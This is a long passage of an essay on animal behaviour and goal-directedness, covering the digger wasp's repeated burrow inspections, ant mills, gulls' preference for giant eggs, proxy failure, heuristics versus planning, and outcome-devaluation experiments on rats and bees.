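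Even a sugary drink is a doubtful example of a supernormal stimulus. Cola is about a tenth sugar, grapes contain more, and honey is about four-fifths sugar, so cola's sweetness is well within the range that people could meet in nature. The bigger change is that sweet drinks are now cheap, always within reach and safe to get, whereas collecting honey meant risking bee stings.

Overeating may also have more to do with what makes people stop eating than with which foods attract them. A gull choosing between two eggs shows which one attracts her more. Someone who finishes a large bag of crisps may have liked the first crisp no more than a roast potato, but the crisps may have done less to make her feel full. If exaggerated taste is the whole cause of overeating, a person who likes two meals equally should eat about the same amount of each, but she may still eat much more of one if the cause lies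 in what makes her stop.

Biologists have applied the idea of an evolutionary trap almost entirely to species other than humans. *Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that writers who discuss humans usually use the term "mismatch" instead, and suggests that this may have kept them from looking closely at the cues that maintain human traps. Studying those cues in food would mean varying sweetness, fat, texture, portion size and price one at a time, as the Groningen group did with the size and colour of eggs.

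People also differ from gulls in that they design the stimuli they respond to. A company can test twenty recipes and sell the one people eat most of, so a product can become more tempting within months without anybody knowing which instinct it appeals to. People can also change the recipe back, tax the product, or keep it out of the house.

Barrett has more faith in self-control, which she thinks our large brains let us use once we recognise what is happening. Self-control may help someone who reaches for sweets because they look good, but it is less likely to help someone whose food leaves her hungry, and changing what she eats might work better.

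## What do the three failures share, and what gets an agent out of them?

An experimenter keeps the wasp's loop going, and the ants keep their mill going with the scent they lay. The gull that picks a giant egg isn't in a loop. She has ranked two objects by size and markings, which normally go with a real egg, and the one she ranks higher has no chick in it.

Ants can trap each other even when no column runs into its own trail. In *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones* (2015), simulated ants looking for food follow the scent of ants looking for the nest, and vice versa. This normally makes sense, because an ant heading home has just come from food. But if the two groups are in certain positions, they follow each other in a circle.

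In all three cases the animal responds to a cue without checking whether the response has achieved its purpose. The wasp has already inspected the nest and found nothing wrong, but she inspects it again. Keijzer quotes the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who wrote that the wasp doesn't seem to understand the purpose of her activity well enough to know when she has accomplished it. The ants, by contrast, keep walking even though they have achieved nothing. The gull can't check when she chooses, because an egg takes about four weeks to hatch.

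### The wasp's routine as a table

Baerends described the routine of his caterpillar-hunting wasp as a chain in which each action normally sets up the next. We can describe the routine of Fabre's cricket-hunting wasp the same way, with four states and a trigger for each action.

| Her state | What she finds | What she does | Her next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| arriving | the cricket is at the entrance | lets go of it and goes down alone | below |
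| below | the nest is in order | comes up | back up |
| back up | the cricket is at the entrance | pulls it in | finished |
| back up | the cricket is out of reach | drags it to the entrance | arriving |

If nobody interferes, the wasp arrives with her cricket, goes below to check the nest, comes back up and drags the cricket inside. In the cricket test, the experimenter moves the cricket out of reach while she is below. She finds the nest in order, comes up and drags the cricket back to the entrance, which puts her in the "arriving" state again.

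In the second round the wasp lets go of the cricket, goes down into the nest, finds it in order, comes up, finds the cricket out of reach and drags it back. The cricket is now where it was before the first round, and nothing else in her or around her has changed, so the third round has to go like the second.

Many real wasps behave more flexibly than the one in the popular story. Keijzer also mentions a 1971 study by Steiner, who put another hunting wasp, *Liris nigra*, into unusual situations. Steiner concluded that the wasp could start new kinds of behaviour in the right circumstances, and that earlier writers had overestimated how fixed its actions and their order were.

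### Why an agent with fixed rules must repeat itself

The wasp in the table has four states, and the cricket can be in three places: at the entrance, a few inches away or in the nest. That makes 12 combinations. If the wasp and the experimenter both follow fixed rules, each combination leads to exactly one other, or to itself.

An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible internal states, so in fixed surroundings it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. The same reasoning works if the surroundings change by fixed rules. If the agent has *n* internal states and the world has *m*, there are *nm* possible pairs, and each pair determines the next. After *nm* steps, *nm* + 1 pairs have come up, counting the first, so at least one has come up twice, and the same sequence follows it each time.

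From then on, the stretch between the two repeats for ever. If the pair leads straight to itself, the agent rests. Otherwise it cycles.

In the cricket test, the wasp repeats a cycle of three steps. Without an experimenter, she comes to rest after three steps, with the cricket in the nest, until she hunts again. But a gull sitting on a plaster egg is also at rest, and a bird that keeps bringing food to her chicks is also in a cycle. So we can't use the proof to tell success from failure without knowing what the resting or cycling does for the animal.

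The limit of *nm* steps can also be extremely high. A hundred nerve cells that are each either on or off have about 10³⁰ possible combined states. At a thousand steps a second, going through them all would take about 40 billion billion years. A wasp has far more nerve cells than that, so she can't have run out of states if she repeats herself after a minute. Most of what changes in her between rounds must have no effect on what she does at the entrance.

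The wasp's rules aren't perfectly fixed either. Antikythera's *Generality* corrects the popular story by citing Fabre's warning that the insect "is not a machine" and has some leeway to deal with what happens.

### Ways out, and what they cost

The simplest way out is to count. Suppose the wasp keeps a tally of how many times she has brought this cricket to the nest. If the tally is below three when she arrives, she goes down and adds one. If it is three, she pulls the cricket straight in and resets the tally to zero. The rest of the table stays the same.

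| Arrival | Tally | What she does | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | goes down alone | moves the cricket |
| second | 1 | goes down alone | moves the cricket |
| third | 2 | goes down alone | moves the cricket |
| fourth | 3 | pulls the cricket in | has no chance to move it |

The tally has four values, so there are now up to 48 combinations instead of 12. The proof still applies, so she must repeat one of them, but the one she repeats is the resting state with the cricket in the nest.

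A counter takes very little memory, but something has to set its limit and reset it to zero. If it is never reset, a wasp that reaches the limit will never inspect a nest again. If the limit is too low, she will skip visits that might have found a parasite. A counter also stops only the loop that it counts. Teschner's wasp on the steep slope lost her caterpillar while she was turning round, and skipping visits would not have stopped it from sliding. Real wasps also don't seem to count exactly. The Peckhams' wasp repeated the visit more often on some days than on others, whereas a fixed counter would have given the same number every day.

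Habituation would make the number less exact. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a weaker response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, and places it among the simplest kinds of learning. Suppose the wasp's tendency to inspect the burrow starts at a strength of 1 and loses a fifth of its strength with every visit, and that she skips the visit once it drops below 0.5. On successive arrivals its strength is 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so she takes the cricket in on the fifth.

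This tendency recovers on its own with time. But if recovery takes a day and her next cricket comes within the hour, she may take it in without any inspection. Howard (2025) mentions a more lasting form of the same problem in *The Irrational Machine*, though he gives no source. Insects that have run into a lid often enough supposedly stop trying to get out, even after somebody removes it.

An agent can also escape by chance, because the proof holds only for agents whose rules involve no randomness. *Reward is not enough* (2022) gives the example of a bee that keeps flying at a window pane, a fixed behavior that sort of works because some bees get out by luck before they starve. Beebe's ant mill also ended by luck, when a tired ant wandered off along the beach.

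If the wasp had a 4% chance of skipping the visit each time, roughly the figure Brockmann's results suggested, she would need 25 arrivals on average to get out of the loop. She would also skip one visit in 25 when nobody was interfering. If one nest in fifty had an intruder, she would miss one intruder for every 1,250 crickets she brought home. That may be an acceptable loss. A 4% chance of forgetting to sting the cricket would do much more harm, so variation is safest in steps that the animal can usually do without.

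Another need may also interrupt the loop, for example if the animal gets hungry or cold, or if it gets dark. On Baerends's theory, such a change would put the wasp into a different internal state. Five of Brockmann's wasps gave up looking for their prey, though nobody knows whether another need was the reason. But the animal then leaves the job undone. A wasp that flies off has to hunt another cricket, even though the first may be lying two inches from her nest.

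Two needs of nearly equal strength can also start a loop. An animal that is slightly hungrier than it is thirsty takes a bite, becomes slightly thirstier than it is hungry, and walks back to the water. It does better to keep eating until its thirst exceeds its hunger by some margin, even though it must put up with the thirst for longer.

### Keeping a record of progress

Counting and habituation both respond to repetition, whether or not the repetition is working. Imagine a goose rolling an egg back to her nest from 40 centimetres away. The egg slips away from her at 30 centimetres, and again at 20. If she gave up after two failures, she would leave it there, although one more pull might bring it in. If she tracked the distance instead, she would carry on. A wasp that tracked her progress would find that her cricket was no nearer to being inside the nest than it was a round earlier.

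An agent can keep such a record in its surroundings instead of its head. A slime mould, a single large cell with no nervous system, leaves slime behind as it crawls. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes how the mould senses this slime and avoids ground it has already explored. Ants also mark where they have been, but their marks attract other ants. An army ant that avoided marked ground would never get stuck in a mill, but it also couldn't follow a raid or find its way home.

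Ants could avoid this with a separate mark for bad trails. In *Hacking the Colony*, Aswale, López and colleagues (2022) study trail-following because engineers use it to coordinate swarms of robots, and they cite the ant mill as evidence that it is fragile. (Their claim that a mill often ends with the collapse of the colony goes further than the recorded cases.) They gave simulated ants a second, warning scent. The ants ignore a food trail where the warning is stronger than the food scent.

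The warning scent reduced but didn't eliminate the damage from false trails, which saboteurs had laid to keep the ants from finding food. We can't infer from this how the scent would work in a mill, where some ant would first have to notice that it had walked a long way without getting anywhere. If ants began to lay the warning after, say, an hour without food, they would break up mills but also close some good trails that happened to be long.

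Even a short record can end a loop. In an example from Howard, a robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest danger score. Square A scores 0.1 and square B scores 0.3. A's other neighbours score 0.9, and B's other neighbours score 0.4. The robot therefore moves back and forth between A and B forever.

Howard says that a small penalty for undoing the last move breaks this cycle. With his numbers, the penalty has to be more than 0.3, three times A's own score, or A still scores better than the squares at 0.4. A penalty that large might also keep the robot from backing out of a real dead end.

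These remedies do little for the gull. She has no rounds to count, and by the time she could learn that nothing will hatch, the breeding season is nearly over. She would need a better cue, or a limit on the size of egg she will accept. The Groningen gulls' fear of the largest model eggs may have acted as a weak limit of this kind.

### Do planners do any better?

A heuristic can be brittle. In *May We Have Your Attention*, a simulated agent had to catch two objects, one after the other. It followed the closer one and then kept going in the same direction. The agent caught both objects in 97% of trials when the second lay in that direction, but in only 46% when it had to turn back. The paper calls this behavior a fixed action pattern, a term from ethology. As with the goose, only one part of the behavior failed, since the agent still caught the first object in 93% of the trials in which it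 had to turn back.

But a planner can get stuck too. Suppose a wasp weighs the effort of visiting her burrow against the benefit each time she arrives with a cricket. A visit takes 1 unit of effort and saves her 2 on average, because she sometimes finds an intruder. If the cricket goes missing during the visit, fetching it takes another 5 units. The visit is worth making as long as the chance of losing the cricket is below one in five.

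Suppose she has made 100 visits, about as many as Fabre's wasp would make in her life if undisturbed, and her cricket has gone missing once. Then an experimenter starts moving it. After ten moves she has lost it on 11 of 110 visits, or one in ten, so she still goes down. Her estimate passes one in five only after 24 moves, and then she takes the cricket straight in. If she had made only ten visits beforehand and lost the cricket on one of them, she would do this after two moves.

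The figures are invented, but they show that a run of twenty repeats, like those Baerends recorded, doesn't rule out learning or even planning. The experienced wasp changes more slowly because she has more evidence that crickets stay put. A cleverer planner would notice that the recent losses all came in a row and suspect that something had changed, but she would need a model of the world in which such changes can happen.

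Planners can also fail by switching plans too easily. Howard describes a robot that recalculates its route at every moment and has two equally long corridors to its goal. A rounding error can make one corridor look better now and the other a moment later, so the robot dithers at the fork. He compares this to a bird that pecks at two identical patches of food in turn without settling on either.

A rounding error can hold the robot up only at the fork. If each corridor is ten steps long and the robot takes one step into the left one, it has nine steps to go on the left and eleven on the right. A rounding error can't outweigh that two-step difference, but a larger error can. Howard found that a robot which had learned to give certain places a high penalty kept making long detours around them, even when it could see the whole map and a safe, shorter route.

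His remedies for dithering are to make the robot stick to its choice for a while, and to let it switch only when the other route is better by a clear margin. Either remedy would make the robot more like Lorenz's goose, who keeps pulling towards the nest once she has begun. It would also share some of her weakness, because it would be slower to turn round if somebody blocked the corridor.

### Planning with a poor measure

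A planner may predict the results of its actions correctly and still fail if it measures success badly. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example from Hanoi. In 1902, French officials there offered a cent for each rat tail to get rid of the city's rats, and people handed in thousands. Then residents began to see live rats without tails, and it turned out that some people were breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than before.

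John and colleagues call this proxy failure. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a goal, as tails stood in for dead rats. They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They apply this to animals as well as governments, since a peahen who chooses a mate by his display is also using a proxy.

The giant egg fits this account only partly. Its size didn't indicate what an egg's size normally does, but an experimenter had brought it, and gulls' preference for large eggs hadn't made any egg larger. Cuckoos are more like the rat breeders, because their eggs evolve to get past the hosts' checks.

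A planner that shared the gull's preference for large eggs could do worse than the gull, which chooses only between the objects in front of it. The planner could consider a thousand objects, pick the largest, and might end up trying to incubate a boulder. Searching more widely helps when the measure is good, but with a poor measure it turns up more objects whose scores are misleading. Still, as *against proxy* points out, a rough measure can be worth using when what we care about is too complicated to measure.

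People can plan, but they may still be susceptible to something like the giant egg. *Irresistible by Design* (Mishra, 2025) compares the egg to AI companions, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend. The comparison holds only if people prefer the program because it exaggerates the signs of friendship, and if they lose something by it. As with sweets and television, experiments on birds can't establish either condition.

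### When a simple rule beats a complex model

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that heuristics are often the better choice, and not just a way to save effort. He calls a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which somebody uses it. One of his examples is take-the-best. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue they have, such as whether a city is the national capital. If only one of the two is, they choose it. If the clue doesn't separate the cities, they go on to the next most reliable one. They decide on the first clue that does separate them and ignore the rest.

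In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule, take-the-best, on twenty real data sets against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. On the cases used to fit them, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases from the same data sets, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%.

Regression did worse on new cases because it had fit chance patterns in the old ones. Suppose a simple rule has an average squared error of 9 + 10/*n* after *n* observations, and a flexible model has one of 160/*n*. The 9 comes from the rule's bias, which more observations don't reduce. With 10 observations, the rule's error is 10 and the model's is 16. With 40, they are 9.25 and 4. The model becomes more accurate than the rule at about 17 observations.

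A digger wasp has only about ten burrows in her life. If she had to learn from her own experience how to stock a nest, she would make many of her mistakes in the first few. An inherited rule draws on what happened to many generations of wasps, so she might do better to follow it than to build her own model, even if she had the brain to do so.

But the 1999 tests drew their new cases from the same data sets as the old ones, so they show that simple rules cope well with little information, not that they cope with a changing world. Once an experimenter starts moving crickets, an inherited rule and a model built on past crickets are both out of date, and more experience from before he came only makes the model slower to change. A wasp with a rule to stop checking the burrow after three failures would get her cricket in sooner than one that planned from a hundred earlier visits.

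## Do these failures show that the animal pursues no goal?

Although planners get stuck too, philosophers have treated the wasp's loop as evidence that she has no goal in mind. Their argument has four steps:

1. The animal acts as if it were trying to bring about some end, such as a cricket in the nest.
2. Somebody changes a detail that leaves the end within easy reach, and the animal fails absurdly.
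3. An animal with the end in mind would notice that it was getting no nearer and try something else.
4. So the animal never had the end in mind, even on the days when it succeeded.

Kim Sterelny put the conclusion most bluntly, writing in a 1990 book quoted by Keijzer that *Sphex* has "a single, invariable behaviour pattern" and that wasps "aren't very thoughtful". Ruth Millikan remarked in 2004 that the wasp doesn't seem to know when she has accomplished her purpose. This supports the third step, because a wasp with a goal in mind should be able to tell when she has reached it.

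Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, added a second wasp to the argument. The female of this Australian species builds a tower three times her own length over her burrow and finishes it with a hanging bell, which is too smooth and steep for a smaller parasitic wasp to climb into. If somebody gradually buries the tower while she is building it, she keeps building. But if somebody buries it after she has started the bell, she carries on with the bell, which ends up half on the ground and useless. If somebody drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds another tower and bell on top of the hole.

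Carruthers explains this as a series of routines, each with a simple stopping rule and no way of going back to an earlier stage. He concludes that the wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal and no beliefs about what each part contributes to it. The buried tower is better evidence for this than the cricket test, because a bell on the ground keeps nothing out, while inspecting the nest again might do some good. The second tower is harder to interpret, because it wastes a great deal of work but does cover the hole.

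### Replies to the argument

The argument holds only if the failure is general, but about a third of Brockmann's wasps stopped repeating the routine in the cricket test. They may have done so by luck, so they don't prove that wasps have goals. But anyone who treats the wasps that kept repeating it as evidence about the species has to count these wasps too.

A wasp that fails every time still fails at only one small part of her work. Keijzer, citing the zoologist Donald Griffin's *Animal Minds* (1992), points out that her repetition doesn't show that insect behaviour is fixed in general. Carruthers would agree. People also have fixed behaviours, such as sneezing, coughing and making much the same face of disgust everywhere, and they still make plans. Keijzer lists Carruthers among the writers who accepted the wasp story without question, but the Carruthers paper he quotes goes on to argue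 that ants and bees have beliefs and desires.

People also fail when an experimenter arranges things to mislead them. Carruthers describes experiments in which people pressed a space bar and a figure sometimes appeared on a screen, while rats pressed a lever and sometimes got food. The figure or food was equally likely to appear whether they pressed or not. When a sound or other signal accompanied the results that came without a press, both people and rats kept acting as if pressing worked.

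Those people wanted an outcome but had a false belief about how to bring it about. The third step of the argument leaves out this possibility. What an agent does depends on what it wants, what it believes and what it is able to do, so a failure can come from any of these. A man who posts a letter in a disused postbox still wants it to arrive. A wasp might want a stocked nest but treat every inspection as necessary, or the inspection might be her only way of turning round to grip her cricket.

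In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer object that the argument measures other animals against people. They write that cognitive scientists used the wasp as an excuse to ignore simple organisms. They would rather start from biology and ask how perceiving, remembering and choosing help keep a particular organism alive. This is a good reason to study wasps, but whether a wasp has a goal still depends on what we mean by a goal.

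### What it means to have a goal

An action can have a purpose without the animal having any goal. Millikan (2021), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, defines the biological purpose of a behaviour as the good effects it had often enough in the past to help explain why the species still has the mechanism behind it. Her example is Amos, a mouse running away from a cat. He is also running towards a broom and towards London, but only getting away from predators helped his ancestors survive.

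The biological purpose of a blink is to keep sand out of the eye, and the animal doesn't have to think about sand for the blink to have that purpose. Likewise, the wasp's twentieth inspection has the same biological purpose as her first, whether or not it does any good. The breakdown argument must therefore be about something more than biological purpose, and there are three main candidates.

In one sense, an animal has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and despite disturbances. *The Things We Do* takes this view, treating actions as how organisms control what they perceive. By this standard, the 12 wasps that completed Brockmann's test had a goal, because they brought their prey back to the entrance wherever she moved it. However, they were very bad at getting it inside while she kept moving it.

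Beebe's ants likewise returned to their column after heavy rain had almost emptied it. They were good at staying on the trail, although it led nowhere. In both cases the failure shows that the animal was pursuing a more immediate goal than the one an observer had in mind. We learn less about this kind of goal from a gull's choice of the giant egg, because that choice doesn't show whether she can get an egg into her nest when something is in the way.

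Dennett's intentional stance gives another meaning to "pursuing a goal". Taking the stance means assuming that an animal has certain desires and beliefs, then predicting that it will do what makes sense given both. If this is the best way to predict its behavior, then in Dennett's sense the animal has those desires. If we assume that a wasp wants her cricket inside and can see that the inspection is wasted, we would predict that she'll drag it straight in. On the rough estimate from Brockmann's figures, that prediction would be wrong about 24 times in 25.

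But if we assume that the wasp wants a freshly inspected nest before anything goes in, we can predict the repetition very well. The cricket test is evidence against only one of the goals we might attribute to her. The same is true of the ants, who behave as if they wanted to stay with the trail rather than get home. The gull's choices fit the stance best, since a preference for large, green, densely speckled eggs predicts which of two model eggs she will retrieve. She seems to have a fairly stable desire that is bad for her when an experimenter intervenes.

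Carruthers thinks prediction is too weak a test for having a goal, because we can treat even the most rigidly programmed behaviour as goal-directed. He requires separate internal states for what the animal believes and what it wants, which combine to produce an action. In this sense, having a goal involves representing an outcome and its value.

The three failures provide the least evidence about goals of this kind, because nobody changed how much the animal valued a cricket, a raid or a chick. A gull might represent a hatching chick and still judge the plaster egg to be better than any egg she had seen before. An ant in a mill might represent her nest but have no better guide to it than the scent trail she is following.

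Millikan warns against assuming that an animal either thinks as people do or represents nothing. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle and length of her dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. With the same signal, she reports where the flowers are and directs other bees to go there. People can represent a fact separately from what to do about it, so someone can know where the nearest bakery is for years without going there. Some animals may have inner states that combine fact and instruction as the dance does, without separately representing what the outcome is worth. The wasp's state when she finds a cricket at the entrance could be one of these, roughly "cricket here, go down", though even that translation may attribute too much to it.

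### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the action stops, a method called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

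The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by making a rat feel sick after it eats the food. The experimenters then let the rats press the lever again but supplied no food. Rats pressed less if their aversion was to the food they had worked for.

Withholding the food was essential, because rats that still got it by pressing could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Sickness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A rat that had only learned "see the lever, press it" should have pressed as much as before. These rats must have connected the lever with a particular food and taken into account what they now thought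 of that food.

Rats don't work out a food's new value by reasoning alone. Carruthers reports that a rat stops working for a food that made it sick only if it has encountered the food again since getting sick. Similarly, hungry rats press a lever for a food no more than nearly full rats do, unless they have eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson concluded that rats have basic drives, which make an experience pleasant or unpleasant, and separate goals, whose value they have to learn.

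Longer training can change the result. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain that rats with moderate training press a lever less for a spoiled food, while rats with extensive training keep pressing. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, and many think that repetition gradually shifts control from one brain system to another. An observer can't distinguish the two kinds of pressing until the food loses its value.

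No fixed number of presses turns an action into a habit. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats formed a habit quickly under one procedure. But ten others, which always had the lever available and got sugar for every fifth press, still adjusted their pressing to the sugar's value after 43 sessions. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats adjusted to the reward's value if a reward became available every 90 seconds on average, but not if one became available every 15 seconds. The rats with more frequent rewards also got more food, so the experiment can't show whether the rate or the amount made the difference. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training.

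Habits are even harder to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times and failed. In one attempt, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Those who had practised longer were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. But 33 presses is very little compared with years of locking the same front door, so this result doesn't rule out that longer repetition produces habits in people.

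People sometimes still act for outcomes that have lost their value. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, participants responded on about 10% of the trials where they should have held back, and one person did so on 64%. Some of these errors were ordinary carelessness, since participants also got about 7% of the other trials wrong. Failing one test doesn't show that a wasp has no goals, just as the 64% doesn't show that this person has none.

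The rats also show that an animal with a stubborn routine may still pursue goals. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants was probably pressing to get that food a few weeks earlier, and may still do other things for their results. The wasp's inspection is probably inherited rather than learned, so it isn't a habit in the psychologists' sense. But she too could adjust other behavior according to its results, even if she doesn't adjust this routine.

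### Tests on insects

The outcome devaluation test is difficult to adapt to a digger wasp. She doesn't eat the crickets she catches, so making her sick of them might not change their value to her larva. The closest test so far may be Baerends's experiment with plaster nests, in which the mother adjusted her deliveries when he changed the food supply. But she had inspected the nest herself, so what she found there may have set the number of deliveries directly, without her representing a well-fed larva.

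Honeybees are easier to test because they like sugar. In *Toxic but Drank*, experimenters strapped bees into harnesses and taught them that a smell came before sugar. Then, four times, they touched some bees' antennae with sugar and followed it with 5 microlitres of an unpleasant liquid instead of a sugary drink. The other bees received the sugar and the liquid separately. The bees' later responses to the smell could show whether they linked it to the sugar's current value. Unlike the rats with their lever, though, the bees didn't have to do anything to earn the sugar. A bee that sticks out its tongue less at the smell has learned something about the sugar, but it may not be acting in order to get it.

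Most of the other evidence concerns finding food and getting home. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* (Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka, 2012) lists insects that learn abstract rules and time intervals, tell numbers apart, and improve their routes between several places. The brain regions involved in insect learning became large in solitary parasitic wasps, about 90 million years before their descendants began to live in colonies. Lihoreau and colleagues suggest that this happened because these wasps had to find and overpower prey and remember where their nests were. The wasp that the story presents as mindless belongs to this group, whose brains were probably shaped by these demanding tasks.

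However, an impressive ability can require few nerve cells. Some paper wasps recognise each other's faces, and Lihoreau and colleagues cite artificial networks that suggest a few hundred nerve cells could be enough for this. Flexible behaviour doesn't prove that an animal represents a goal either. Carruthers gives the example of male crickets that wait silently near a singing male and intercept the females he attracts. If the singer disappears, a silent male may start to sing, but a built-in rule could produce that switch.

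Carruthers's best case for beliefs and desires in insects is the honeybee. In a study published in 2000, Randolf Menzel and colleagues took bees that had never foraged more than a few metres from the nest and released them at random places much further away. The bees flew home quickly. They may have had something like a map, or they may have learned which way to fly from each landmark. Either way, they could reach the same destination from starting points they had never used before.

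In a more striking experiment, researchers trained some bees to feed on a boat in the middle of a lake and others to feed on the shore, at the same distance from the hive. When the researchers made the sugar much stronger, both groups danced to show other bees where it was. No bees that followed the dances flew out over the water while the boat was in the middle, but more went as it moved closer to the far shore. If they refused because they knew that the dance pointed to a lake, they were combining what another bee had told them with what they remembered. Carruthers reports this only as something that researchers have claimed. The claim comes from James Gould, and other scientists could not directly repeat another of his experiments, which seemed to show bees using a map.

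Carruthers also relies on the fact that bees use the same information for different ends. A bee that has learned that nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive can fly north when it wants nectar and south when it wants to go home. It is also less likely to dance about food that is far away or poor, so it must somehow weigh distance against quality. He argues that bees need beliefs that can combine with different desires to do this. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he adds that insects and spiders with such minds could be objects of sympathy and moral concern, though he doesn't think having beliefs makes an animal conscious.

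*On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* (2008) tries to show that Carruthers's view is absurd by asking which other systems, natural or artificial, would have beliefs and desires by the same standard. Carruthers could accept that some machines would qualify. The objection works only against someone who is more confident that simple machines have no beliefs than that bees have them.

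### Can a set of rules pursue a goal?

Some writers on agency think a set of interacting heuristics can pursue a goal reliably. Others think reliable pursuit soon requires a model of the world and a way to search for plans.

Argentine ants support the first side. Their colonies have several nests, and Lihoreau and colleagues describe how the ants connect them with a network of trails that is close to the shortest possible. Like army ants, they lay scent as they walk and follow one another's trails. Suppose two trails join the same nests, one 5 metres long and the other 10. In the time one ant takes to walk the long trail, another can walk the short one twice and leave twice as much scent on each stretch. The short trail then attracts more ants, which add more scent, while the scent on the long one evaporates.

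No ant compares the two lengths or knows that the colony is looking for a short network. But if a trail gets blocked, the ants can build up another by following the same rules. So the colony pursues short connections in the sense that it steers towards them from many different starting points. However, if a shorter path opens after the ants have heavily marked an old one, the old scent may keep them on the longer route.

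*The Road to Wanting*, an essay in the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the other side. It counts even a thermostat as slightly "wantlike", because it keeps a house within a range of temperatures whatever the weather. But a thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67°F will run the heating forever, because it can't predict that the house should be warm by now. The essay ranks wasps above thermostats and beavers above wasps. It argues that animals did better as they came to learn from failure, predict results and look for actions that would get them what they wanted.

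The essay compares a driver who memorises turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station, with one who learns the street map. Ten places have 90 one-way routes between them, and an eleventh adds another 20. The first driver has to learn each route separately, while the second only has to learn where the new place is. Rules can work perfectly on familiar routes, but the number of rules a driver needs grows much faster than the number of places.

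Carruthers makes a similar argument about bees. If a bee had a separate set of rules for each task, it would need at least five, for scouting, going home, dancing, returning to food and following another bee's directions. Each set would have to repeat the same demanding calculations of distance and direction. But a single unit could work out where things are, and all five sets of simple rules could use the result. The rule "When hungry, fly to the stored place" would work for any place the bee could store.

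In the case of that rule, the disagreement is partly about words. The rule ties an action to a cue, as a heuristic does, but the bee's action depends on a stored representation of a place. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that the change from memorised rules to planning can be gradual, and that the wasps that escaped Fabre's loop may only have had a slightly better set of rules. It also argues that this kind of flexibility must have been useful at every stage, or mice would have kept brains that were as small and used as little energy as a spider's. That is plausible, though a larger brain can also allow sharper senses and finer control of more muscles.

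The two sides should still expect different results when an animal has to combine things it learned separately. Carruthers describes an experiment in which rats found food in two rooms of a maze, one small and dark, the other large and white. The next day, they got food in a large white room and a shock in a small dark one, both outside the maze. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room, although nothing bad had ever happened to them in the maze's dark room.

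A similar experiment could test bees by training them to collect sugar at two places with different scents, then pairing one scent with something unpleasant in the laboratory. If the bees had only memorised two rewarding routes, they should leave the hive for both places as often as before, and turn back only when they met the unpleasant scent. If they represented what each place offered and what it was now worth, more of them should head for the place with the other scent on their first flight after the pairing.
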